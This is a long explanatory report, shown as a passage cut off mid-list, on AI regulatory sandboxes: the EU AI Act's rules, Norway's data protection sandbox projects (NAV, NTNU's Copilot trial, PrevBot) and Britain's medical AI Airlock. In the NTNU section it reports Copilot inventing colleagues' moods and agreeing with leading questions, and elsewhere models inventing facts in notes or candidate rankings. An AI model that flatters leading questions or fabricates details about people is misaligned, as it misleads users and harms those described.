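# What AI regulatory sandboxes have tested and learned so far

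## What is an AI regulatory sandbox, and what can one offer?

In 2021 Norway's welfare agency, NAV, hoped to use a machine-learning model to predict how long a person's sick leave would last, so that caseworkers could skip some unnecessary follow-up meetings. NAV was unsure whether the law allowed this and spent several months on the question with the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. The authority concluded that NAV could probably use such predictions to support its caseworkers, but that the legal basis for training the model on old case files was much less certain.

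A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a public authority works with selected organisations on new products under agreed conditions. In an AI regulatory sandbox, the products use artificial intelligence. Each organisation hopes to find out how the rules apply to its product or how well the product performs. The authority hopes to learn things it can later use in guidance, enforcement or proposals to change the law, which officials call regulatory learning.

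Published definitions tend to be narrower. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a supervised space where companies test a product in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. NAV's project would not qualify, since it consisted mostly of legal analysis. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* quotes a broader definition from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. This definition covers developing, training, validating and testing an AI system, with real-world conditions only "where appropriate". The term "sandbox" comes from software, where it means a sealed environment in which a program can run without harming anything outside. Most AI sandboxes don't seal the product off in this way, and the same law usually applies inside as outside, but with a regulator involved.

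### From finance to privacy and AI

The first regulatory sandbox opened in Britain in 2016, for financial technology. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises British financial firms, let companies try new services on a small number of real customers. Firms need the FCA's authorisation to offer most financial services in Britain, so the FCA could grant one that covered only the trial. It could also waive or modify some of its own rules, or promise in a letter to take no enforcement action while the firm kept to the agreed terms. Financial regulators around the world copied the scheme, and Marcelin notes studies that credit fintech sandboxes with reducing legal uncertainty and increasing venture investment.

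Data protection authorities took up the idea next, but they had less to offer. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened its sandbox in 2019, and Norway's authority followed with its first projects in 2021. Most organisations need no licence to use personal data, so neither authority could offer one on easier terms. The main rules are also set in legislation, which the authorities enforce but cannot suspend, so they could offer only advice.

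Other regulators then built sandboxes specifically for AI. Britain's medicines and medical devices regulator started the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI used as a medical device, and the FCA added programmes in which financial firms develop and try out AI. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. Spain began work with 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. The United Arab Emirates took a different approach in 2019 with its Regulations Lab, or RegLab, which can issue temporary licences for technologies that existing law does not cover.

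Sandboxes were optional before the AI Act, which requires every EU member state to have access to at least one AI sandbox, by August 2027 under the current deadline. The Act also changed their purpose. Fintech sandboxes helped new products operate under older rules that fitted them badly, while AI Act sandboxes help products comply with a new law that was written for them and that nobody has much practice applying. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as a new and unique setting, given the broad range of risks involved. Financial regulators specialise in one sector, but an authority running an AI Act sandbox may have to handle a recruitment tool one month and a medical device the next.

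### How a project runs

A project normally starts with a public call for applications, sometimes on a theme such as health care. Applicants describe their product and the problem they want help with. The authority then picks a handful, because each project takes months of staff time.

The EU rules give the most detail on how an authority might choose applicants. The European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), listed five criteria: the applicant's need for a sandbox, the potential for regulatory learning, the contribution to the public interest, the maturity and economic viability of the proposal, and how innovative the system was. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the viability criterion, warning in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) that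 authorities might find viability complex or even impossible to judge. The Commission adopted the final regulation on 10 November 2026. Its recitals (the explanatory preamble to an EU law), which the Norwegian legal site Europalov reproduces in *KI-forordningen* (2026), mention maturity but not viability. They also advise that participation should focus on issues where the law is uncertain.

A company whose legal position is clear has little reason to apply to a sandbox, and an authority has little reason to accept it. Sandbox projects are hard cases that officials chose partly for what others could learn from them, so readers can't infer much from their outcomes about how the average AI product would fare.

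After selection comes scoping, in which the two sides cut a broad worry ("is this legal?") down to questions they can answer in the time they have. NAV's project came down to whether the agency had a legal ground for using the data, whether the model would treat people fairly, and how caseworkers could explain its predictions. Many programmes write the result into a sandbox plan. The Commission's draft listed what such a plan should contain, including:

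- a timeline with an end date
- the aims and scope of the work
- the legal requirements under examination
- whether the system uses personal data
- safeguards against risk, with a procedure for serious incidents where the parties consider one necessary

The work might be a series of workshops, a review of the company's documents, or a run of tests, depending partly on how far along the product is. According to Marcelin, Claudio Novelli and colleagues argue that a system in early development needs different support from one nearly ready for sale, and that a sandbox should offer separate tracks. At the end, the authority usually writes an exit report on what the participants did and concluded. The company then decides whether to launch, change or drop the product.

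### Advice, testing and relief

Sandboxes differ most in what they offer, and the shared name hides this. There are three main things on the menu.

When giving advice, the authority explains how it thinks the law applies to a particular product. The advice carries weight because it comes from the body that enforces the rules, though a court or another regulator may later interpret the same law differently. The authority can give advice without anyone running the product.

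Technical testing means running the AI product to measure how often it errs and to check whether it does worse for some groups of people or whether a hostile user can make it misbehave. Good results do not make a product lawful, because even a very accurate model may have been built with data that its maker had no right to use.

Regulatory relief is a temporary exemption from a rule or a promise not to fine. It was central to the original fintech sandbox concept and remains part of the general European one, but AI sandboxes have mostly not offered it. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, which allow for temporary exemptions or flexibility, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

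| Programme | Advice on the law | Technical testing | Regulatory relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Data Protection Authority | Yes, the core of the programme | Rarely | No exemptions |
| UK, ICO sandbox | Yes | Rarely | Some comfort about enforcement for accidental breaches |
| UK, AI Airlock | Yes | Yes | None |
| UK, FCA's AI programmes | Yes | Yes | None as standard |
| Singapore, Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Little | Yes, the core of the programme | None, and no regulatory approval |
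| Spain, AI sandbox | Yes | Mostly self-assessment by the companies | None; the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply |
| EU, sandboxes under Article 57 of the AI Act | Yes | Yes, including in real-world conditions | No fines, if the participant meets certain conditions |
| UAE, RegLab | Some | Live trials | Temporary licences |

Norway and Singapore are at opposite ends of the range of what sandboxes offer. A Norwegian project can end with a careful opinion on a model whose error rate nobody measured in the sandbox, while a Singaporean project can end with detailed measurements but no official view on whether the product complies with any rules. Counts of "sandbox projects" across countries therefore combine quite different things.

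### Personal data and the need for a legal basis

NAV's difficulty came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Norway applies it too, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified from it, either directly or in combination with other information. Names are personal data, and so are case numbers that can be traced to a name.

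An organisation needs a legal basis, a ground that the law recognises, for each use of personal data. The six legal bases are the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, and the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. Using health data and some other sensitive data requires a further justification.

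An AI project needs a legal basis both for building a model and for using it, because these are separate uses of data. NAV's governing law clearly lets it follow up people on sick leave, and a prediction about a current case can count as part of that work. But training the model uses the files of thousands of people whose cases closed long ago and who gain nothing from it, under a law written with casework in mind. Sandbox projects repeatedly face the question of whether an organisation may reuse data it collected for another purpose.

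Joining a sandbox does not by itself give a developer a legal basis for using personal data. The EDPS noted that Article 59 of the AI Act has special rules for reusing personal data in a sandbox, but only to develop AI systems in the public interest. Everyone else needs an ordinary legal basis. To prevent confusion, the EDPS asked the Commission to state this in the recitals of the sandbox regulation. The adopted recitals omit it, though they do call for data protection authorities to supervise the use of personal data in sandboxes. The omission doesn't change the law, but a start-up that reads only the sandbox rules could miss the requirement.

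The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did relax one restriction on the use of sensitive data. To check whether a system discriminates by ethnicity, for example, a company may need data on ethnicity, which is among the most protected kinds. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission, where strictly necessary, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Wider changes to the GDPR were still being negotiated when the amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

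### High-risk systems and Article 57

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and product safety law requires an outside check before the product is sold. Systems for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and border control, are also high-risk, although some are exempt if they pose no significant risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must among other things manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. It must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. The provider can sometimes do this alone, but in other cases a notified body, an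 accredited outside inspector, must take part.

Article 57 sets out the rules for the sandbox. The 2026 amendments changed its provisions on the sandbox plan and cooperation between authorities, and added the option of an EU-level sandbox. They left the paragraphs on exit reports, suspension, fines and liability unchanged from 2024.

Suppose a start-up has built software that ranks job applicants and applies to join a sandbox. According to the European Commission's *Article 58* page, the authority must answer within three months and normally cannot charge a company of that size. The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. The amended Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, allows the start-up to develop, train, test and validate the software under that plan for a limited time before it goes on sale.

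The plan can include testing in real-world conditions, here perhaps with an employer and actual applicants. Since 2026 the details of such a test go into the sandbox plan itself, so the start-up doesn't need a second document. The authority must first agree specific safeguards with the start-up. If the test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must be reduced, and if that is impossible the authority can suspend the test or end the start-up's participation. Companies can also test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox under Article 60, which the Digital Omnibus widened to cover more regulated products. The authority's close guidance, the exit report and the protection from fines are available only to companies that join a sandbox.

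The exit report describes the project's activities, results and lessons, and the start-up can also ask for written proof of what it completed. The start-up may use both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies, and the market surveillance authorities that police products already on sale, must take them "positively into account", so as to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A company that follows an official European technical standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that others must assume it complies until someone shows otherwise. Under the recitals of the November 2026 regulation, leaving a sandbox creates no such presumption and is not an approval to sell. A notified body could therefore fail a product despite a favourable exit report. How much time the report saves will depend on how inspectors interpret "reasonable", and there is no practice yet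 to indicate how they will.

The exit report can be published only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. Authorities must put their annual reports, or at least abstracts of them, online. Norway's authority routinely publishes its exit reports, so the public record from AI Act sandboxes could contain less than Norway's.

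If the start-up keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the AI Act. Protection from fines under other laws depends on whether the authorities responsible for those laws took part. For example, the start-up would be safe from GDPR fines only if the data protection authority had taken an active part in supervising the ranking software and given guidance on compliance. The Act's sentence on fines mentions only "prospective providers", while the one before it mentions both providers and prospective providers. A company that enters a sandbox to rework a product it already sells might therefore want to check that it is covered before relying on this protection.

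The start-up remains liable for damage. An applicant harmed in the trial can still sue under ordinary liability law, and the start-up cannot use the authority's supervision as a defence. Article 57 therefore removes the threat of a state penalty but preserves third parties' claims, which seems fair because job applicants never agreed to the sandbox plan.

### Models and the applications built on them

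The start-up in this example may not have made the AI model its product uses. Many companies now build on a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. The application is everything that turns the model into a product for a particular use: the instructions it receives, the documents it can search, the filters on its output, the screen a recruiter sees and the rules about when a human has to check. The application's maker can change all of these, but it usually cannot look inside the model or retrain it from scratch, and the model's developer may replace the model with a new version at any time.

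European law follows the same division. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Article 57 covers AI systems. The EU-level sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may now set up also takes systems, but it comes closest to the model developers because, with some exceptions, it covers systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model.

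The distinction affects what a sandbox can find. A test of the ranking software might reveal that it invents qualifications for some candidates. The start-up could add a check that catches most of these inventions, and the sandbox would record the problem as solved, but the model and every other product built on it would still tend to invent information. The EDPS warned in a footnote to its comments that sandboxes that work only sector by sector may observe the surface of a risk and miss its structural causes. It gave invented answers and bias in language models as examples of problems that cut across sectors, and it recommended combining sector-specific sandboxes with technology-specific ones.

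## What did Norway's data protection sandbox conclude about AI projects?

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ran 16 sandbox projects between 2021 and the end of 2024, most lasting three to six months. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, count nine that dealt directly with public services or administration and four more with some public-sector element. Hospitals, schools, the police, the welfare agency and Oslo's public transport company took part.

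Datatilsynet had lobbied for a sandbox for some years, prompted partly by its officials' visit to the ICO in Britain. Like the ICO, it grants no exemptions from the law. It offers participants free guidance, and in exchange they accept full openness about the assessments made along the way. Participants can ignore the guidance, but they remain responsible for obeying the law and could in theory face an inspection by Datatilsynet later.

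### Helping many by helping one

Datatilsynet accepted four of the 25 organisations that applied in the first round and four of 21 in the second. According to Paul and Åm, it looked for privacy-friendly innovation, public value, and applicants based in Norway with a real use for the sandbox. Applicants also had to accept publicity. Officials turned away projects that were clearly illegal or had little public value, though they would not tell the researchers which ones.

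One official said the sandbox was meant for "helping many by helping one". Answering a question that matters to only one company, the official said, is just ordinary guidance. Legal uncertainty therefore makes a project more attractive, since many other organisations probably share it. Officials also wanted a mix of nearly finished products, where they could discuss actual data flows, and early ideas, where there was still time to change the design.

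The sandbox tilted towards the public sector unintentionally, because participants had to commit their own staff, and in Norway large public bodies can spare people more easily than start-ups can. The later turn towards generative AI is harder to explain. DataGuidance's *Norway* (2023) reports that the authority called it an unplanned common thread among the four projects of the fifth round, while Paul and Åm found that officials presented it as a strategic way to build their own expertise. An internal committee chooses the projects, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate.

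### NTNU tries out Microsoft 365 Copilot

One of those four projects came from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. NTNU wanted to know whether a large public organisation could start using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft launched in November 2023 inside Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs.

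Copilot draws on the organisation's own files, unlike an ordinary chatbot. When an employee types a request, Copilot searches the emails, documents, calendar entries and chats they can open. It sends the request and what it finds to a large language model, which writes an answer. Copilot then accesses the same files again (NTNU's project team didn't know why) and shows the result in Word or Outlook.

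Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, describe how the university went about it. They started from NTNU's list of 376 administrative processes and picked 15 that involved only open information, such as planning conferences and drafting annual reports. Together with Datatilsynet they then chose three tasks that most public bodies would recognise:

- gathering information for a policy study and writing a first draft
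- producing minutes from a recorded meeting
- handling cases that arrive by email

Five IT administrators got access first. They looked mainly for files that too many people could open, and closed off some areas they thought Copilot should not reach. Once the team judged Copilot safe enough, they let in more testers, first up to 10 and then up to 15.

NTNU's data protection officer had asked the testers to remove other people's personal data from their own files beforehand. They replied that they had tens of thousands of emails and chat messages, too many to review in time. The project leader accepted this, partly because the first five testers did not work with sensitive data or personnel matters. That was sensible for a trial, but it meant starting with people whose mailboxes raised fewer concerns than, for example, a student adviser's.

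Datatilsynet wanted testers to do the same real task in plain Word, then with the Microsoft tools they already had, then with Copilot, and to repeat it to see whether the answers changed. But Copilot didn't support Norwegian until the practical phase was almost over, and NTNU had to change the tests as it went. NTNU published no separate results, reasoning that they might already be out of date. This was one of the few Norwegian projects in which people ran the product, but the public got only observations, with no error rates or figures for time saved.

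Copilot worked very well for people who already knew the subject, because they could spot its mistakes. It could condense large files in minutes, where a person might need days. On some tasks, though, checking the output took longer than doing the job by hand. Copilot also treated drafts and final documents alike.

Email caused the most trouble. People who write to a university do not expect an AI tool to process their message, and they can't take it back after sending it. Paul and Åm point out that a student who emails to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness would be sharing health data with Copilot. NTNU also worried about job applicants. If someone applies for two posts, the university has to treat the applications as separate cases, but a tool that searches across everything could carry an assessment from one into the other.

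Copilot could also create new personal data. A user could ask what mood a named colleague was in and get an answer based on emails, chats and meeting transcripts. Copilot was likely to invent feelings when it had too little material, and it tended to agree with leading questions. Skipenes and colleagues give the example of asking whether a colleague, Heine, doesn't seem a bit grumpy today. Employees had no way of finding out that someone had asked such a question about them.

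The team disputed a claim it had repeatedly heard, that Copilot brings no new risk because it can access only what the user already can. It argued that a manager who wanted to judge a colleague's mood from years of messages could now do so in seconds instead of many hours. NTNU has more than 70,000 user accounts, and the team assumed that if something is possible, somebody will do it. I think the team has the better argument, because the difficulty of searching had been protecting people, even though it wasn't written into any rule.

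Datatilsynet's exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), describes a case at the University of Oslo, where every employee had been able to open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments. The university argued that the exposure was less serious because staff would have had to search for the files or stumble on them. Datatilsynet normally gives that argument some weight, but it would carry much less at a workplace with Copilot, which finds obscure files that users may not know they can open.

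### Why Copilot could not have one legal basis

NTNU had tried to cover Copilot as a whole in its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before any use of personal data that is likely to carry a high risk. The assessment named one legal basis, legitimate interests, for "Copilot in operation". Datatilsynet rejected this because people can use Copilot for many purposes, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for each one. For the same reason, it found that the document did not meet the GDPR's requirements for what an assessment must contain.

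Under the authority's slower method, the university should describe how staff do each task today, list what Copilot would add, and ask whether the existing legal basis still covers the result. In most cases, that depends on whether using Copilot is necessary. If the university could reasonably achieve the same purpose as effectively by less intrusive means, it can't use Copilot for that task.

This method gives different results for the three test tasks. Drafting a policy study may involve no personal data until Copilot pulls in nearby emails and chats, so the university would need a legal basis where it previously needed none. Meeting minutes already contain names and a summary of what people said, but Copilot adds a recording, voices and a transcript. For the email task, Datatilsynet's example was checking whether an application to a master's programme is complete. Staff already search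 old correspondence to do this, so the question is whether Copilot searches more of it or combines it in new ways.

Consent would seldom help, because employees and students depend on the university and may not be able to consent freely. A person can also consent only to the use of their own data, but a single request may draw on many people's data. Copilot also logs each employee's requests, and Norwegian rules restrict employers from monitoring how staff use electronic equipment. Datatilsynet thought this restriction probably covered the log, although an exception for running the network might apply.

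The project did not cover sensitive data, Microsoft's own role under the GDPR or transfers of data abroad. Leaving out sensitive data is a large gap, because health information in emails was among NTNU's main worries. Datatilsynet did advise organisations to consider tasks involving such data carefully or avoid them.

Overall, it concluded that Norwegian organisations can use Copilot, but not all of them and not for everything. NTNU decided against a full rollout, partly because its files and access rights were not well enough organised, and chose to introduce Copilot gradually, starting with selected roles. NTNU had recommended switching off Copilot's access to informal areas such as chat and email, but Datatilsynet said the product then lacked such fine-grained controls, including one for users' mailboxes.

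Other organisations used the work. Vestland fylkeskommune, a county authority with its own Copilot project, thanks NTNU for close contact and shared information in its *Utdrag fra midtvegsrapport* (2025). Datatilsynet later pointed to the exit report in its *Skriftlig innspill til Malthe Sorenssen utvalget*, its advice to a government committee on AI in higher education. This is decent evidence that the material circulated, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision because of it.

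### NAV and the files of former patients

NAV, the welfare agency, brought its sick-leave project to Datatilsynet at a much later stage, with a tool almost ready for use and a thorough legal analysis. Norwegian law requires NAV to meet with the employee and employer by week 26 of a sick leave, unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to hold it, so it must estimate who will have recovered nine weeks later. The model would predict this, and an early mock-up showed the caseworker three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one.

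Public bodies usually rely on the GDPR's legal basis for public tasks, which needs support from national law. The more intrusive the use of data, the clearer that national law has to be. In its *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), the data protection authority Datatilsynet accepted that the provisions NAV cited might cover NAV's predictions, but doubted that they were specific enough for training, which would draw on diagnoses, sick-leave histories and doctors' free-text notes from closed cases.

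Paul and Åm present this as a conclusion that NAV had no sufficient legal basis, while the exit report only expresses doubt. The difference may be small in practice, because the authority also required a lawful basis for development before the model could be used. The short English summary, Datatilsynet's *NAV*, omits that condition and states that NAV has a legal basis for using AI as support. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that half the project was safe to go ahead.

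The project also examined what would happen if NAV fully automated the decision, as it eventually hoped to do. The GDPR generally bars fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Datatilsynet thought that an automated summons to a meeting might fall under this ban, because the person has to attend and could in the worst case lose sick pay. An automated decision to skip the meeting might be allowed if the person had a real chance to ask for one. Datatilsynet also warned that a busy caseworker who was formally in charge might still approve every prediction without considering it.

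The two sides found a conflict between fairness and data protection that they did not resolve. To check whether the model treats a group unfairly, NAV may need information about group membership that the model never uses. Protecting people better against discrimination would then require processing more personal data.

Datatilsynet called for a clear legal basis in legislation if NAV was to develop the model further. It argued that a public consultation would also give the use of AI in government democratic legitimacy. An official who worked on the case told Paul and Åm that when the authority met legal barriers to innovation, it aimed to press the ministry for changes. Apparently nothing had come of this by the time Paul and Åm wrote, which surprised their interviewees, given NAV's size and political influence. The sandbox had no means of pursuing the matter, and one official said the authority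 does no further work on a project once it is finished.

### Police chat logs, school exercises and archived email

Three other projects had problems similar to NAV's. The Norwegian Police University College wanted to build PrevBot, a tool that would monitor the open internet for adults grooming children. Datatilsynet's *The Norwegian Police University College* describes a plan to train it on chat logs from criminal cases in which courts had found that grooming took place.

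Datatilsynet saw no legal basis for collecting live chatroom conversations to build linguistic fingerprints of the people writing. It also found no sufficient basis in the Police Databases Act for training on old criminal cases. Even so, officials told the launch webinar in March 2024 that their 10-to-12-page answer was advice on how to proceed more than a yes or no. Paul and Åm quote one official who thought the tool could prevent serious crime but could also become a means of mass surveillance. They record no later deployment or change in the law.

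The AVT project concerned learning analytics, software that tracks how pupils do on digital exercises and suggests what they should work on next. Its members were the Norwegian Association of Local and Regional Authorities, a research centre at the University of Bergen and Oslo's education agency. They discussed whether schools could use their obligation to adapt teaching to each pupil as the legal basis for processing pupils' data. Datatilsynet thought they could not, because a school can meet that obligation without a data-heavy AI system. The schools would have to rely on the public-interest basis instead, and the national law behind it was too weak to support training a model on pupils' data.

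In this case the Education Act was already under revision, so the authority advised the project to use the amendment to obtain a proper legal basis. Paul and Åm do not report whether this worked. They are uneasy about the advice because the same officials are supposed to enforce the rules they were helping a participant to change.

The software company Simplifai had a product that reads public bodies' incoming email and helps archive it. Norway's water and energy directorate, NVE, joined the project to work out how a public buyer should assess such a product. Datatilsynet accepted that public bodies' legal duty to keep records could justify using AI for filing, but not necessarily continual learning, in which the software keeps adjusting itself using the emails it processes. The duty is fulfilled once a citizen's letter is in the archive, so using the letter again to improve how the software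 handles other people's letters is a further purpose that needs its own legal basis. Datatilsynet recommended new archive legislation to regulate this.

A buyer could easily miss the distinction, because continual learning may look like an ordinary product feature. A public body in this position should probably ask the supplier whether the learning can be switched off.

### Helse Bergen and Ruter

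Helse Bergen, a hospital trust, had an easier time. It had built a tool to identify patients at high risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge, so that health services could follow them up better. The project examined what such a tool should look like to comply with data protection law. Paul and Åm describe the project as technically and legally mature, with a fully developed system, and say the authority could concentrate on how to run it responsibly. They report no dispute about the legal basis for training. One official said the authority had expected to learn a lot from the step-by-step thinking of experienced public bodies. The two researchers count Helse Bergen and NAV among these.

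Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, planned an app that would give personal travel recommendations and keep some of the data on the passenger's phone. The project considered whether Ruter would still be the data controller, the organisation that the GDPR holds responsible because it decides why and how to use the data. Ruter would see less of the data, but it would still design the app and choose what the app does with the data. Paul and Åm report the uncertainty without a firm answer. The published report dealt largely with transparency, meaning how Ruter could explain the app's use of data to passengers.

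### Why training data was the usual obstacle

Most of these conclusions concern the law on personal data, and lawyers could have reached them without seeing the software run. Datatilsynet, which ran the sandbox, enforces privacy law, so it asked privacy questions. A medical regulator would have found other problems in the same hospital tool. Bias also came up, most directly in a project at Akershus University Hospital (Ahus), where Datatilsynet and Norway's equality ombud together examined an algorithm that predicts heart failure.

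Of those questions, the legal basis for training was the most frequent problem. It came up in some form in the NAV, PrevBot, AVT and Simplifai projects. Datatilsynet wrote in the NAV report that the laws that let public bodies use personal data are seldom written in a way that allows machine learning.

The high share of public bodies probably exaggerates the pattern. Public bodies depend on specific statutes, whereas a private company can more often invoke its legitimate interests. The one clear private comparison is Juridisk ABC, which wanted to train a legal assistant called LawAi on court decisions and received a more favourable answer. DataGuidance's *Norway* (2024) reports that the training could be lawful if the company removed identifying details quickly and effectively. The obstacle may therefore be smaller for companies, particularly where they can remove names early, but one case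 is not enough to establish this.

According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), the sandbox's official aims were to shorten the time from development to market and to produce systems that could serve as examples. The cases here offer little evidence that it did either. They did produce reasoning that other organisations can reuse, and a well-argued warning could be more useful than an example system to an organisation about to spend money on training a model.

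### Projects since 2025

In 2022, Datatilsynet widened the sandbox from AI to digitalisation in general, and the newer reports reflect this. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists six, on the following subjects.

| Report | Participant | Subject | Does it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mobai and partners | Verifying identity with biometrics and encryption | Yes, biometric verification |
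| May 2025 | Ahus | Letting someone else act for a patient in digital home monitoring | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Several payment companies | Sharing data to combat payment fraud | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Stø, the company behind BankID | Wider collection and sharing of data from BankID, an electronic identity service | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift | A channel for tips about insurance fraud | Not mentioned |
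| February 2026 | Eika Gruppen and KPMG | Sharing data between banks to combat money laundering | Not mentioned |

The published summaries of the last five projects describe questions about who may share or handle which data, so they don't belong in a count of Norwegian AI sandbox projects. The answers could still matter to AI developers later, because banks use AI to detect fraud. The list also gives a November 2025 date for Finterai, a start-up that wanted to train anti-money-laundering models without pooling banks' data. That project is older, since it appears in slides that Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency, made while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

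Datatilsynet ran the four February 2026 projects jointly with Norway's financial regulator. The conclusion on money laundering was that current rules leave banks limited room to share data. Datatilsynet notes that Eika and KPMG wrote the final report themselves, based on the regulators' guidance, and participants in the insurance project did the same. These reports are weaker evidence of the official view than the earlier exit reports because they give the participants' account of what the authorities advised.

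These projects had an advantage over NAV's. Lawmakers were already consulting on the Financial Institutions Act, and Datatilsynet used experience from the sandbox in that consultation. The AVT project had a similar opportunity with the Education Act. A sandbox can probably influence legislation more easily when a revision is already under way than when someone must first persuade a ministry to begin one, as with NAV.

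The sandbox was still active at the end of 2025, and Datatilsynet lists it as a priority area in its annual report for that year. Its role under Norway's planned AI law was less clear. Norway is outside the EU but intends to bring the AI Act into national law, and when Paul and Åm wrote, it had not yet redesigned the sandbox for the Act or given the task to another authority. Much of the experience should still apply, since the slides from Digdir match several projects, including NAV, AVT, Helse Bergen and Simplifai, to high-risk categories in the draft Act. A new sandbox would also have to cover accuracy, human oversight and other requirements that Datatilsynet had little reason to examine.

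It might even help with NAV's problem by offering the special rules on reusing data in Article 59 of the AI Act, which Datatilsynet's sandbox could not offer. NAV would still need its own legal basis for any training it did after leaving the sandbox.

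## What has the UK learned from testing medical AI in the AI Airlock?

Norway's sandbox raised privacy questions, but hospitals also need to know whether an AI product is safe for patients. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is responsible for this, and it runs the AI Airlock with the health department and the National Health Service (NHS). Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. But the main British regulations on medical devices date from 2002 and suit products that behave the same way every time and seldom change, unlike much AI software.

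Four products completed a pilot between April 2024 and March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), seven more took part in a second phase from April 2025 to March 2026, and the health department has funded a three-year third phase from April 2026. Each participant brings a question that the current rules don't clearly answer.

| Phase | Participant | Product | Question |
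|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Philips Healthcare | AutoImpression, a radiology tool | Can artificial radiology reports serve as test data? |
| Pilot | AutoMedica | SmartGuideline, which answers questions from medical guidelines | Can a design choice stop a language model from inventing information? |
| Pilot | OncoFlow | OncoFlow, a cancer care tool | How much explanation should an AI product give, and to whom? |
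| Pilot | Newton's Tree | FAMOS, which monitors other AI products in hospitals | Can live monitoring reveal problems before they cause harm? |
| 2 | TORTUS AI | TORTUS, which writes notes of consultations | When does a note-taking tool begin to influence medical decisions? |
| 2 | Numan | Nu, a health coach in a weight-loss app | When does a wellbeing product become a medical device? |
| 2 | NHS England | Safe Summarisation, which summarises hospital stays | How can developers keep updating a product safely? |
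| 2 | Eye2Gene | Eye2Gene, which looks for inherited eye disease in retinal scans | Which updates need fresh approval? |
| 2 | DeepX Health | DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions | Can a company plan in advance to correct bias or reduce human checks? |
| 2 | Panakeia | PANProfiler Colorectal, which examines images of bowel tumours | Which measures of performance suit an AI diagnostic test? |
| 2 | University College London | Octopath, which counts cells in cancer tissue | How can anyone judge an AI that finds more than the experts do? |

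### Three settings, with the companies in charge

The Airlock examines products in three settings. In a simulation workshop, regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and technical experts discuss how the rules would apply to a product in invented scenarios, without having to run it. In a virtual test, the company runs the product on data in a controlled computer environment. In a real-world test, the product runs where people would use it, such as a hospital, but its output is not used in patients' care.

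The MHRA includes tests on old or artificial data under the third label, "real-world testing", and it doesn't regard any of these tests as clinical investigations, the formal studies of how a device performs on patients.

Judging by the participants' own accounts in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS AI's was the only phase 2 product tried on live consultations. Panakeia wrote that it did no testing in a real clinical environment, and NHS England wrote that all its evidence came from a simulated environment with artificial data. The programme report, however, lists all three as having done both virtual and real-world testing. The other four participants only took part in workshops.

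The companies carried out every virtual and real-world test, analysed the results and wrote the case studies, while the MHRA helped them refine their questions and advised on methods. The figures are therefore closer to a careful self-assessment than to an independent inspection, and each company had an interest in its own safety features doing well.

### TORTUS and the limits of a note-taker

TORTUS transcribes a conversation between clinician and patient, then uses a large language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note or a referral letter. GPs, hospitals and emergency services in Britain already use it. The clinician has to review each note before adding it to the patient's record.

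A product's intended purpose is its maker's statement of what it is for, who should use it and on which patients. It determines whether the product is a medical device and, if so, its risk class. Makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest class, certify the products themselves. For higher classes, they need an assessment by an Approved Body, the British counterpart of the EU's notified body. TORTUS is a self-certified Class I device because its stated purpose is documentation, and the company expressly excludes decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

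A language model can cross that line without anyone intending it to. If it adds a symptom that nobody mentioned, the next doctor who reads the note may treat the patient differently. TORTUS AI calls this scope drift, and measured it in three steps:

- software split each note into short passages and looked for support for each one in the transcript
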